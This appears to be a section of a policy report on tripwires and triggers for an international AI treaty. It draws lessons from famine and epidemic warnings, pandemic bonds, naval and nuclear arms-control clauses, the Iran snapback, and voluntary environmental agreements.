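A treaty could apply its limits once models are on course to reach 0.70 within a year, rather than at a fixed number. The trigger would then adjust automatically when progress sped up. But the parties would have to agree on the current rate of progress, and they would again have to wait for enough data to tell an acceleration from noise.

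### How long treaties take

Twelve months is a short time for governments that haven't agreed on what to do. Here is how long three successful treaties took. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Total |
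|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 11 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 17 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The Montreal Protocol looks fast if the count leaves out the negotiations on a more general ozone treaty, which began in 1982. Counting from then gives seven years. The test ban looks slow, but drafting was never the main obstacle, and the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. By then the three governments had given up on banning underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect them.

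Even the Montreal Protocol's two years and one month would be too long for governments that start negotiating only when a model reaches the tripwire. To leave enough time at the 2026 rate, the tripwire would have to be at about 1.03, a worse score than GPT-3.5's 0.99, so governments would have needed to start negotiating before ChatGPT existed.

These three treaties may also give too optimistic an impression, because all of them entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still has not entered into force. The Chernobyl notification treaty entered into force only six months after the accident, but it did not limit what anyone could build.

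A trigger can't speed up negotiations, so it helps only if the parties agree on a response before the threshold is crossed. They can then use the response time to carry it out.

### Warnings before tipping points

It would help if a system showed signs of approaching a threshold. Ecologists have looked for such signs in lakes, fisheries and the climate, which can change slowly for decades and then shift abruptly into a different state.

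In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues described a warning sign: many different systems might recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are near a tipping point. For example, a lake close to turning permanently murky takes longer than a healthy one to clear after a storm stirs up mud.

A simple model shows what an observer could measure. Let *x* be the distance from the normal state, and let a fraction *a* of any disturbance remain after each time step:

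next *x* = *a* × current *x* + random noise

As the system gets closer to tipping, *a* approaches 1, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. The swings also get larger, because the variance of *x* is the variance of the noise divided by (1 − *a*²). If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the disturbances haven't changed. Observers could notice these changes without knowing where the tipping point is, which would be useful for AI.

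Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a lake in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, until the food web changed, and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. This is good evidence that the signs exist, though the researchers knew a change was coming and what would cause it.

Researchers often test a warning sign on historical collapses, but finding the sign before most collapses doesn't show that most systems with the sign will collapse. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings made this objection in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point but could still die out through bad luck. Among the populations that died out, the supposed warning signs appeared far more often than expected by chance. A population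 that dies out through bad luck has usually drifted far from its normal state first, and the drift looks like slow recovery.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5 percent of systems collapse, and that a warning sign appears before 80 percent of collapses but also in 20 percent of systems that stay stable. Among 1,000 systems, the sign would appear in 40 that collapse and 190 that don't, so a system with the sign would have only about a 17 percent chance of collapsing.

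AI researchers could make the same mistake by studying only the jumps that came before major advances. GPT-4.5 had a noticeably better log-perplexity than GPT-4o, but Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, released later, scored little better than GPT-4. Anyone who treated GPT-4.5 as the start of an acceleration in pretraining would have been about a year early. People also need a record of the jumps that weren't followed by major advances to judge how seriously to take the next one.

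It is also unclear whether AI development has a tipping point of this kind. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems would be a feedback loop, as some ecological collapses are. But unlike a lake, an industry that grows every year has no normal state to return to. Slow recovery from disturbances is therefore unlikely to be a useful indicator, at least without a much better model of AI progress.

People remember the disasters that follow because the response was late, so these cases have the selection problem too. They show what happened between the warning and the response, but not how often warnings go unheeded.

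### Somalia, 2010 to 2011

In August 2010, two monitoring organisations, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network and the UN's food security unit for Somalia, began warning of a food crisis. Forecasts pointed to poor rains later that year, and the rains failed. In March 2011 the two organisations warned that parts of Somalia could face famine if the next rains also failed. The United Nations declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011.

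Large-scale funding arrived only after the declaration, as Oxfam and Save the Children described in *A Dangerous Delay* (2012). By then almost a year had passed since the first warnings. A later study by Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them before the declaration.

Part of the explanation is the definition of famine. On the international scale, an area is in famine only if at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In an area of a million people, that death rate means 200 deaths a day. The definition is useful for describing a disaster accurately, but it is a terrible trigger for action because people have to die before an area meets it.

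The monitors had done their job, so better forecasts would not have solved the problem. Donors had no agreement to act when a forecast reached a certain level, and two obstacles also made them hesitate. The armed Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had restricted aid agencies there, and American counterterrorism law made some agencies afraid of prosecution if their supplies reached the group. The famine declaration made inaction much harder to defend, although it removed neither obstacle.

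The response can be faster. When monitors warned of another famine in Somalia in early 2017, donors sent money within weeks, before conditions reached the famine threshold that had prompted the response in 2011. Many people still died of hunger and disease, but there was no famine. The memory of 2011 probably helped, and governments cannot create such a memory for a new danger.

### Ebola, 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. A week later, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak's geographical spread unprecedented, and on 21 June it said the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after its first announcement.

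WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. They worried that it would anger the affected countries and harm their economies. WHO had also been accused of raising a false alarm after it declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009 and the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared.

Unlike in Somalia, most of the harm came after the declaration. WHO had counted 932 deaths by early August, and the final total was more than 11,000. But the delay could still have done harm. In September 2014, WHO's Ebola response team estimated that cases were doubling about every 16 days in Guinea, 24 days in Liberia and 30 days in Sierra Leone. Even at the slowest rate, an epidemic would quadruple between early June and early August, and the response would have to be that much larger.

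WHO had no numerical threshold. It had to judge whether an event was extraordinary and needed a coordinated international response, and it could only declare an emergency or not. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2015 recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that officials could raise concern earlier without the full political consequences of declaring an emergency. When governments amended the rules in 2024, they added a level above the existing one, called a pandemic emergency. The new level might help with the next disaster on the scale of COVID-19, but it does not make it easier to give an early warning.

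### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic, the World Bank tried to replace this kind of judgement with a formula. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of similar insurance contracts. Investors earned high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of their money would go to poor countries dealing with it.

The bonds' payout conditions included the number of deaths, the spread to other countries, the growth of the outbreak and the time since it began. These conditions were objective enough for investors to price the risk, but they were hard to meet. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country and almost all the deaths were in Congo. A separate cash fund that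 didn't depend on these conditions provided some money.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out slowly for COVID-19. The rules required at least 12 weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak, and evidence that it was still growing in poorer countries. The outbreak did not meet all the conditions until mid-April 2020, about three and a half months after China first reported cases to WHO. By then, around 150,000 people had died. The bonds paid about $196 million, divided among 64 countries. The World Bank did not issue a second set.

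Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the pandemic bonds paid out only after too many people had died, and that the money would do more good if countries spent it on preparing for outbreaks. COVID-19 largely supported her criticism. The bonds had an indicator, a threshold, a judge and an automatic consequence, and still failed to provide early help. Strict conditions protected investors from paying for minor outbreaks, so investors' interests pushed the threshold towards the point where a disaster was undeniable. An AI company negotiating the threshold for its own halt would have a similar interest in setting it late.

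### Deciding before the flood

The most encouraging examples come from a smaller and less famous programme. In forecast-based financing, which the Red Cross and Red Crescent have developed since the mid-2010s, an aid agency settles three questions before a disaster is in sight:

1. Which forecast is serious enough to act on?
2. Where will the money come from?
3. What will people do with it?

When a forecast reaches the threshold, the agency releases the money and staff carry out the plan, without having to launch an appeal or meet to decide whether the danger is real. The international Red Cross federation opened a fund for this in 2018.

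The threshold follows from a simple comparison. Early action makes sense if

probability of disaster × loss prevented > cost of acting

If an action costs $1 million and would prevent $4 million in losses, the agency should act when the probability is above 25 percent. At exactly 25 percent, three out of four alarms will be false. The agency accepts this in advance, so a false alarm doesn't become a scandal, a protection WHO lacked after 2009.

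In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh reached the threshold in a similar United Nations scheme. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 20,000 households, most of them before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Ashley Pople and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones the programme had not managed to pay. Those that got the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, they had lost less property, and their borrowing had cost them less.

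Clemens Gros and colleagues (2019) studied Red Cross payments made before the 2017 floods in Bangladesh, and also found better access to food and less high-interest borrowing. Neither study assigned households to the two groups at random, so some of the difference could come from which households were easier to reach. But the results agree, and it is unsurprising that money is more useful before a flood than after one.

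This success would be hard to repeat with AI. Forecasters can check a flood threshold against decades of river levels, but nobody has a record of AI disasters to compare with log-perplexity. A false alarm in Bangladesh also wastes little money, because a poor household still benefits from the $53 if the flood never comes. A false alarm that halts AI training could cost companies billions of dollars. A halt could still be worthwhile if it had even a small chance of preventing a large enough catastrophe, but the parties would have to estimate both the chance and the damage with very little evidence.

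False alarms do less harm if the first response is small. The Bangladesh scheme had one threshold for preparing, based on a forecast up to ten days ahead, and another for sending the money about five days ahead. With AI, a fairly weak warning could be enough to bring in more evaluators and require monthly scores instead of quarterly ones, which would also shorten the wait for the evidence needed to justify a halt.

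## What do triggers in arms control treaties show?

An aid agency can set a trigger for its own spending without asking anyone else. A treaty trigger has to work between governments that distrust each other. Arms control negotiators have written such triggers since at least 1930, for several different purposes:

| Effect of the trigger | Example | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases countries from a limit | London Naval Treaties, 1930 and 1936 | A country outside the treaty builds too many warships, or too large ones | The parties raised their own limits |
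| Restores penalties | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | A party to the deal reports a serious breach | UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Starts a treaty | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named countries ratify | The treaty has never entered into force |
| Sets a deadline for talks | NATO's missile decision, 1979 | No agreement by late 1983 | NATO deployed the missiles, and a treaty followed four years later |

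### The escalator clauses

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit their smaller warships, but France and Italy did not join that part. Britain feared that French and Italian rivalry would threaten it in the Mediterranean, so the negotiators added an escape clause as an afterthought, according to the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936).

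Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, let any of the three countries exceed its limits if it judged that an outsider's new ships materially affected its national security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase. People soon called this the escalator clause.

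Britain used it in July 1936. Other European countries had started or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons it was allowed. The United States said that it would do the same. Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate increase was

40,000 × 105,500 / 150,000 ≈ 28,000 tons

In less than two months, submarines in Europe had become a reason for larger fleets in the Pacific. Japan chose to keep 11,059 tons of extra destroyers and 15,598 tons of extra submarines, according to Papers Past's *OLD NAVAL VESSELS*. The clause allowed increases only in destroyers, the category Britain had named, so Japan stretched it by keeping the submarines.

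Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty in March 1936, with two more triggers. The first would have reduced the maximum size of battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but only if every party to the Washington treaty agreed by 1 April 1937. Hansard (1937), the official record of debates in Parliament, reports the British foreign secretary's statement that Japan refused on 27 March. The maximum therefore stayed at 16 inches without a further decision. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, the United States asked the other naval powers to reconsider. The request failed, and the United States gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next five battleships and kept them, so preparing early for the stricter limit left it with smaller guns than those on the new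 American ships.

The second trigger, Article 25 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (also reproduced by NavWeaps), was a new escalator clause, stricter than the old one. A party could exceed the limits only if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them, and only after consulting the other parties and waiting three months.

It was hard to find out whether that had happened. In 1936 naval attachés in Tokyo already expected Japan to build battleships of up to 50,000 tons, according to a telegram published by the US State Department. Japan ordered the battleship Yamato in March 1937 and started building it in November. When the treaty's parties asked about its plans in February 1938, Japan refused to give details and said, according to Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*, that its silence was no evidence that it was building oversized ships.

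Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, privately acknowledged in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He preferred to rely on Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, but later that month he agreed to use Article 25. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed saying that Japan's refusal to answer left "no alternative" but to accept the reports. In effect, the parties treated this refusal as proof that Japan had crossed the threshold.

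They were right about that but wrong about the size. On 30 June 1938 they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard (1938), this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on. The United States had wanted no limit at all. Yamato displaced about 63,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. They detected the ship about a year after it was ordered, and the limit they then set was about 18,000 tons too low to match it.

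### Leaving for "supreme interests"

Since 1963, many nuclear treaties have let a country withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The country usually has to give three or six months' notice. This trigger is more subjective than an escalator clause, which refers to something another country has built.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early.

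The United States used the withdrawal clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to leave it in 2002. It gave six months' notice and cited possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Russia, the other party, had done nothing to trigger the withdrawal. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In 2003, it said it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments still don't accept that it left properly, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

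The argument for withdrawal clauses is that governments sign more readily if they can leave. Finke also thinks that a country with no acceptable way to leave is more likely to break the agreement. That is plausible, and open withdrawal is at least easier to notice than secret cheating. But as triggers, these clauses specify only a consequence, with no indicator or threshold for when it should follow.

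### Iran and the reversed veto

In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto an ordinary Security Council resolution restoring them.

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this by changing what the Council would vote on:

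1. A party to the deal tells the Council that Iran has significantly failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief.
3. If it doesn't, the earlier sanctions return.

Sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep the relief (UN News, 2025), a design that became known as snapback. Russia and China could not force that vote through, because the United States, Britain or France could each veto it.

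Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, with nine against and two abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese resolution to delay the sanctions by six months also failed (The Star, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September. Earlier bans on Iranian activities, including uranium enrichment, also returned, according to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025).

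The mechanism worked as its designers intended, against the wishes of two permanent members, but it was slow. France told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, about six years before anyone in Europe used the mechanism. The Europeans started the process seven weeks before their right to use it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They had been using the threat to bargain, and even then offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks, cooperated with inspectors and dealt with concerns about its uranium.

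States also disagreed over who could start the process. The United States tried in 2020, two years after President Trump abandoned the deal. Thirteen Council members refused to recognise the attempt, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a party. In 2025 Russia argued that the Europeans had not followed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification.

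Restoring the sanctions on Iran did not bring back inspections. Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement for cooperating with the IAEA's inspectors, and in September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The designers had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring needed to enforce them. Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The sanctions remain in force (i24NEWS, *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran*, 2026), though Russia disputes this because it considers Resolution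 2231 to have expired.

### A treaty that needs 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 countries named in an annex have ratified it. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. This requirement was meant to prevent a ban that applied to everyone except the countries most able to build a bomb.

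Each of the 44 can therefore block the treaty for everyone. Even if each country had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. The actual obstacles are political. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

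The treaty has still done some good. Its monitoring network is running, and since 1998 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. But until the treaty enters into force, no country can demand an on-site inspection under it. A treaty can require fewer ratifications to enter into force. The 1963 test ban needed only three, from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, but China and France tested in the atmosphere after it took effect.

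### NATO's deadline

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not the continental United States. In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer talks on limiting such missiles. If the talks succeeded, NATO could deploy fewer.

NATO could carry out the consequence without Soviet consent, which made the threat more credible. It did need the consent of its own members, though, and hundreds of thousands of people marched against the plan. The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November 1983. The West German parliament confirmed its country's part in the deployment on 22 November. Pershing II missiles began arriving in West Germany the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

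When the deadline passed, there were more missiles and negotiations had stopped. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

People still disagree about how much credit the deadline deserves. Its defenders argue that the Soviet Union would not have given up its missiles if NATO had none to trade. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and stopped insisting on limits to American missile defence as part of the same deal. Both probably mattered. The deployment gave the Americans something to offer, but it had been under way for more than a year before a Soviet leader willing to accept took office.

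The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 under its "supreme interests" clause, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### How nuclear inspectors set thresholds

The IAEA has had more practice than most organisations at turning a vague danger into a number. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use. They work with "significant quantities", each being roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for some loss during production. They combine this with a timeliness goal for detecting a diversion:

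| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | About 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

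Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium more often than spent fuel. An AI treaty could similarly require more frequent tests as models approached a limit. But for the most dangerous materials, the one-month detection goal is longer than the estimated time to make weapon components, so inspectors could meet the goal and still be too late.

Critics have also argued for years that the quantities are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and later designs needed less. Measurement error is another problem. If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and checks on the plant's design.

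Crossing one of these thresholds doesn't automatically restrict anyone. Before the Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, Iran had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Davenport. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's board can report a country to the Security Council, but the Council must then decide what to do, and any permanent member can veto a new penalty.

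### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT) starting in 1976. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

Neither side could measure the other's explosions directly. Seismologists estimated the yield from the size of the seismic waves, using a relation roughly like this:

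magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the rock. American scientists knew most about their own test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on colder and more stable rock, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal abroad. If the signal is stronger by 0.3 magnitude and an observer ignores the difference, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 380 kilotons.

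From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the government was not correcting enough for the difference in geology between the US and Soviet test sites. In 1988 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Even with a good correction, the uncertainty was about a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. The two governments had expected some trouble of this kind and agreed from the start that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

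The United States and the Soviet Union made progress on the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty by measuring nuclear tests together. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists set up instruments at its test site and measure an explosion there. A 1990 protocol allowed on-site measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and both countries finally ratified the treaty.

Log-perplexity has a similar problem, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Correcting for this is much easier than correcting for geology. But comparing models also requires a shared test text and some access to each company's systems. The test ban is a discouraging precedent for such cooperation, since the two governments took 14 years to arrange joint measurements.

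### How the test moratorium collapsed

The 1974 treaty covered only underground tests because the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already banned the others. A voluntary halt preceded the 1963 treaty. In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but it resumed in the autumn. The United States and Britain offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty began. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well.

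Nobody had agreed on what would end the halt in nuclear testing. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no commitment to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The treaty talks were stuck on how many inspections to allow to check for underground tests. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later.

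The Soviet Union secretly prepared to end its moratorium on nuclear testing and carried out dozens of tests in autumn 1961, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start a major series in the atmosphere. The moratorium therefore gave an advantage to the country that had prepared to leave it. A company could do something similar during a voluntary halt in AI training by keeping a large run ready to start.

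The binding Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came less than two years after the voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed, but no agreed trigger produced it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty easier to agree on. Most of the nuclear tests ever carried out took place underground after 1963, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons.

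### Did any trigger tighten limits automatically?

None of these triggers tightened a limit simply because a measurement had crossed a threshold. The snapback came closest, since it renewed the ban on Iranian enrichment without a new Security Council decision. But three governments had to choose to start it, and they waited years to do so. The rule on gun size was completely automatic, but it kept the looser limit. The "significant quantity" threshold affects how inspectors work. NATO's deadline led to more weapons before any reductions.

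Governments have preferred clauses that release them from a limit to clauses that tighten it. This is understandable, because a government can decline to use a release clause but can't be sure of escaping a tightening one. The evidence that triggers the tightening may also come from a rival or an uncertain test.

The snapback's most useful feature is that the stricter outcome was the default if the Council failed to agree, so delay and disagreement did not help Iran. Some proposals for AI treaties borrow this feature. It was easier to accept in 2015 because the restrictions would fall only on Iran, which had no veto and badly wanted relief from sanctions. In an AI treaty between the United States and China, each country would have to accept a default that could stop its own companies.

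### Where the comparison with AI fails

The largest difference is what a country gains by matching a rival. If Japan built a bigger battleship, the United States could restore the balance by building one too. Matching a rival also works for AI if the main danger is falling behind, but if the danger is that people lose control of the system, a second uncontrollable system would add to the risk. An escalator clause in an AI treaty could therefore release countries from the limit when they most needed it.

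AI also develops faster than warships did. Yamato took about four years to build, which gave other navies time to respond even though they noticed late. Finke reports that developers have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and therefore recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty. A three-month consultation like the one in Article 25 would use up most of those four months.

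Training compute is also a less stable measure than ship tonnage. A 35,000-ton ship weighed the same in 1938 as in 1922, but a training run of a given size produces a better model each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This is sensible, but governments would have to accept a limit that keeps getting stricter, which the naval powers never did.

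Naval negotiators also had trouble choosing what to measure. They spent years negotiating limits on the size of battleships and their guns, but American aircraft later sank the Japanese battleships Yamato and Musashi. The treaties also limited aircraft carriers, but negotiators focused mostly on battleships. AI negotiators may be even less certain what to measure.

Finally, a breach is harder to reverse with AI than with missiles. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could count the other side's missiles and watch them being destroyed. A company can copy a model's weights in hours, and nobody can confirm that it has deleted the last copy. Unlike the missiles, AI also has more than a billion users, and many businesses would object if a treaty took away a system they relied on.

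## When have governments replaced voluntary limits with binding ones?

Few voluntary limits in arms control have become binding because of evidence agreed in advance. Environmental regulators have come closer, usually by accepting an industry's promise and threatening to legislate if the promise fails. Economists have a simple model of when such threats work.

### Promises made under threat

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treated the promise as a bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm. If they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a mandate with probability *p*. The firm compares a certain cost with an uncertain but larger one, and accepts the agreement if

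voluntary cost ≤ *p* × cost of the mandate

A firm facing a 30 percent chance of a mandate that would cost it 100 has reason to spend up to 30 on voluntary restraint to avoid it. A firm that bargains well may spend less.

The voluntary cut can exceed 30 percent of what the law would require, because the first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest. If costs rise with the square of the reduction, and a mandated cut of 10 units costs 100, then a firm willing to spend 30 will cut √30, or about 5.5 units. The regulator is certain to get more than half of the mandated reduction, without a fight in the legislature.

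If the firm doesn't believe the threat, it will agree to smaller cuts. At a 5 percent chance of a mandate, it will spend at most 5 and cut about 2.2 units. The firm acts on its own estimate of that chance, so a government that keeps mentioning legislation but never drafts any gets smaller cuts each time.

A distant threat of legislation is also weak. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considered voluntary agreements that can be enforced only by passing the law later. A firm may sign such an agreement to postpone the law, without intending to comply. If the firm discounts future costs by 10 percent a year and the law is five years away, a mandate costing 100 counts as only 62 today, and a 30 percent chance of that mandate justifies spending about 19 on voluntary restraint.

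Firms can weaken the threat of legislation by restraining themselves first. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) show in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* that a firm's early, modest restraint leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one passed. Frontier safety policies could have this effect on AI legislation, whatever the companies intend. So far there is some evidence of the opposite, since GovAI credits those policies with preparing the ground for existing laws.

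When several firms are involved, one can also free-ride by doing nothing and still benefit if its rivals' restraint prevents a law. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

The model fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that a firm would rather avoid the mandate, but Anthropic says it wants rules that bind its competitors too, and threatening a company with rules it wants achieves little. A threat would have more effect on companies that would lose from a law, but they know that Trump opposes federal legislation. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. If they are right, the White House accord's remark that legislation "may make sense"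 over time is unlikely to persuade a reluctant signatory to show much restraint.

### European carmakers miss their target

In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. EU governments wanted to cut that to 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted legal limits and objected in principle to a deal with the industry. In June 1998 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it would consider binding legislation if its talks with carmakers failed. A month later the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised an average of 140 grams by 2008.

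The deal with ACEA had most of the parts of a trigger. The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) says that every manufacturer would use the same official test, national governments would supply the sales data, and the Commission would report on progress each year. The deal also set an intermediate range for 2003, which DieselNet's *EU* gives as 165 to 170 grams. If ACEA missed it, the Commission would review the deal and consider proposing a law. In return, ACEA assumed that there would be no new regulation while it kept its promise.

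The tripwire was in the wrong place. Even the bottom of the range required only 44 percent of the promised reduction, when 62 percent of the time would have passed. A straight line from ACEA's own 1995 average to its target shows how far behind it could fall without setting off the alarm:

| Year | ACEA's average (g/km) | Straight line to the target (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 185 |
| 2000 | 169.2 | 167.7 |
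| 2003 | 162.5 | 157.3 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 153.8 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 146.9 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140 |

ACEA reached the range three years early, in 2000, and was below it by 2003. Because both sides had reasonably expected progress to be slow at first and to speed up once new technology spread, only a very poor start could have counted as a warning.

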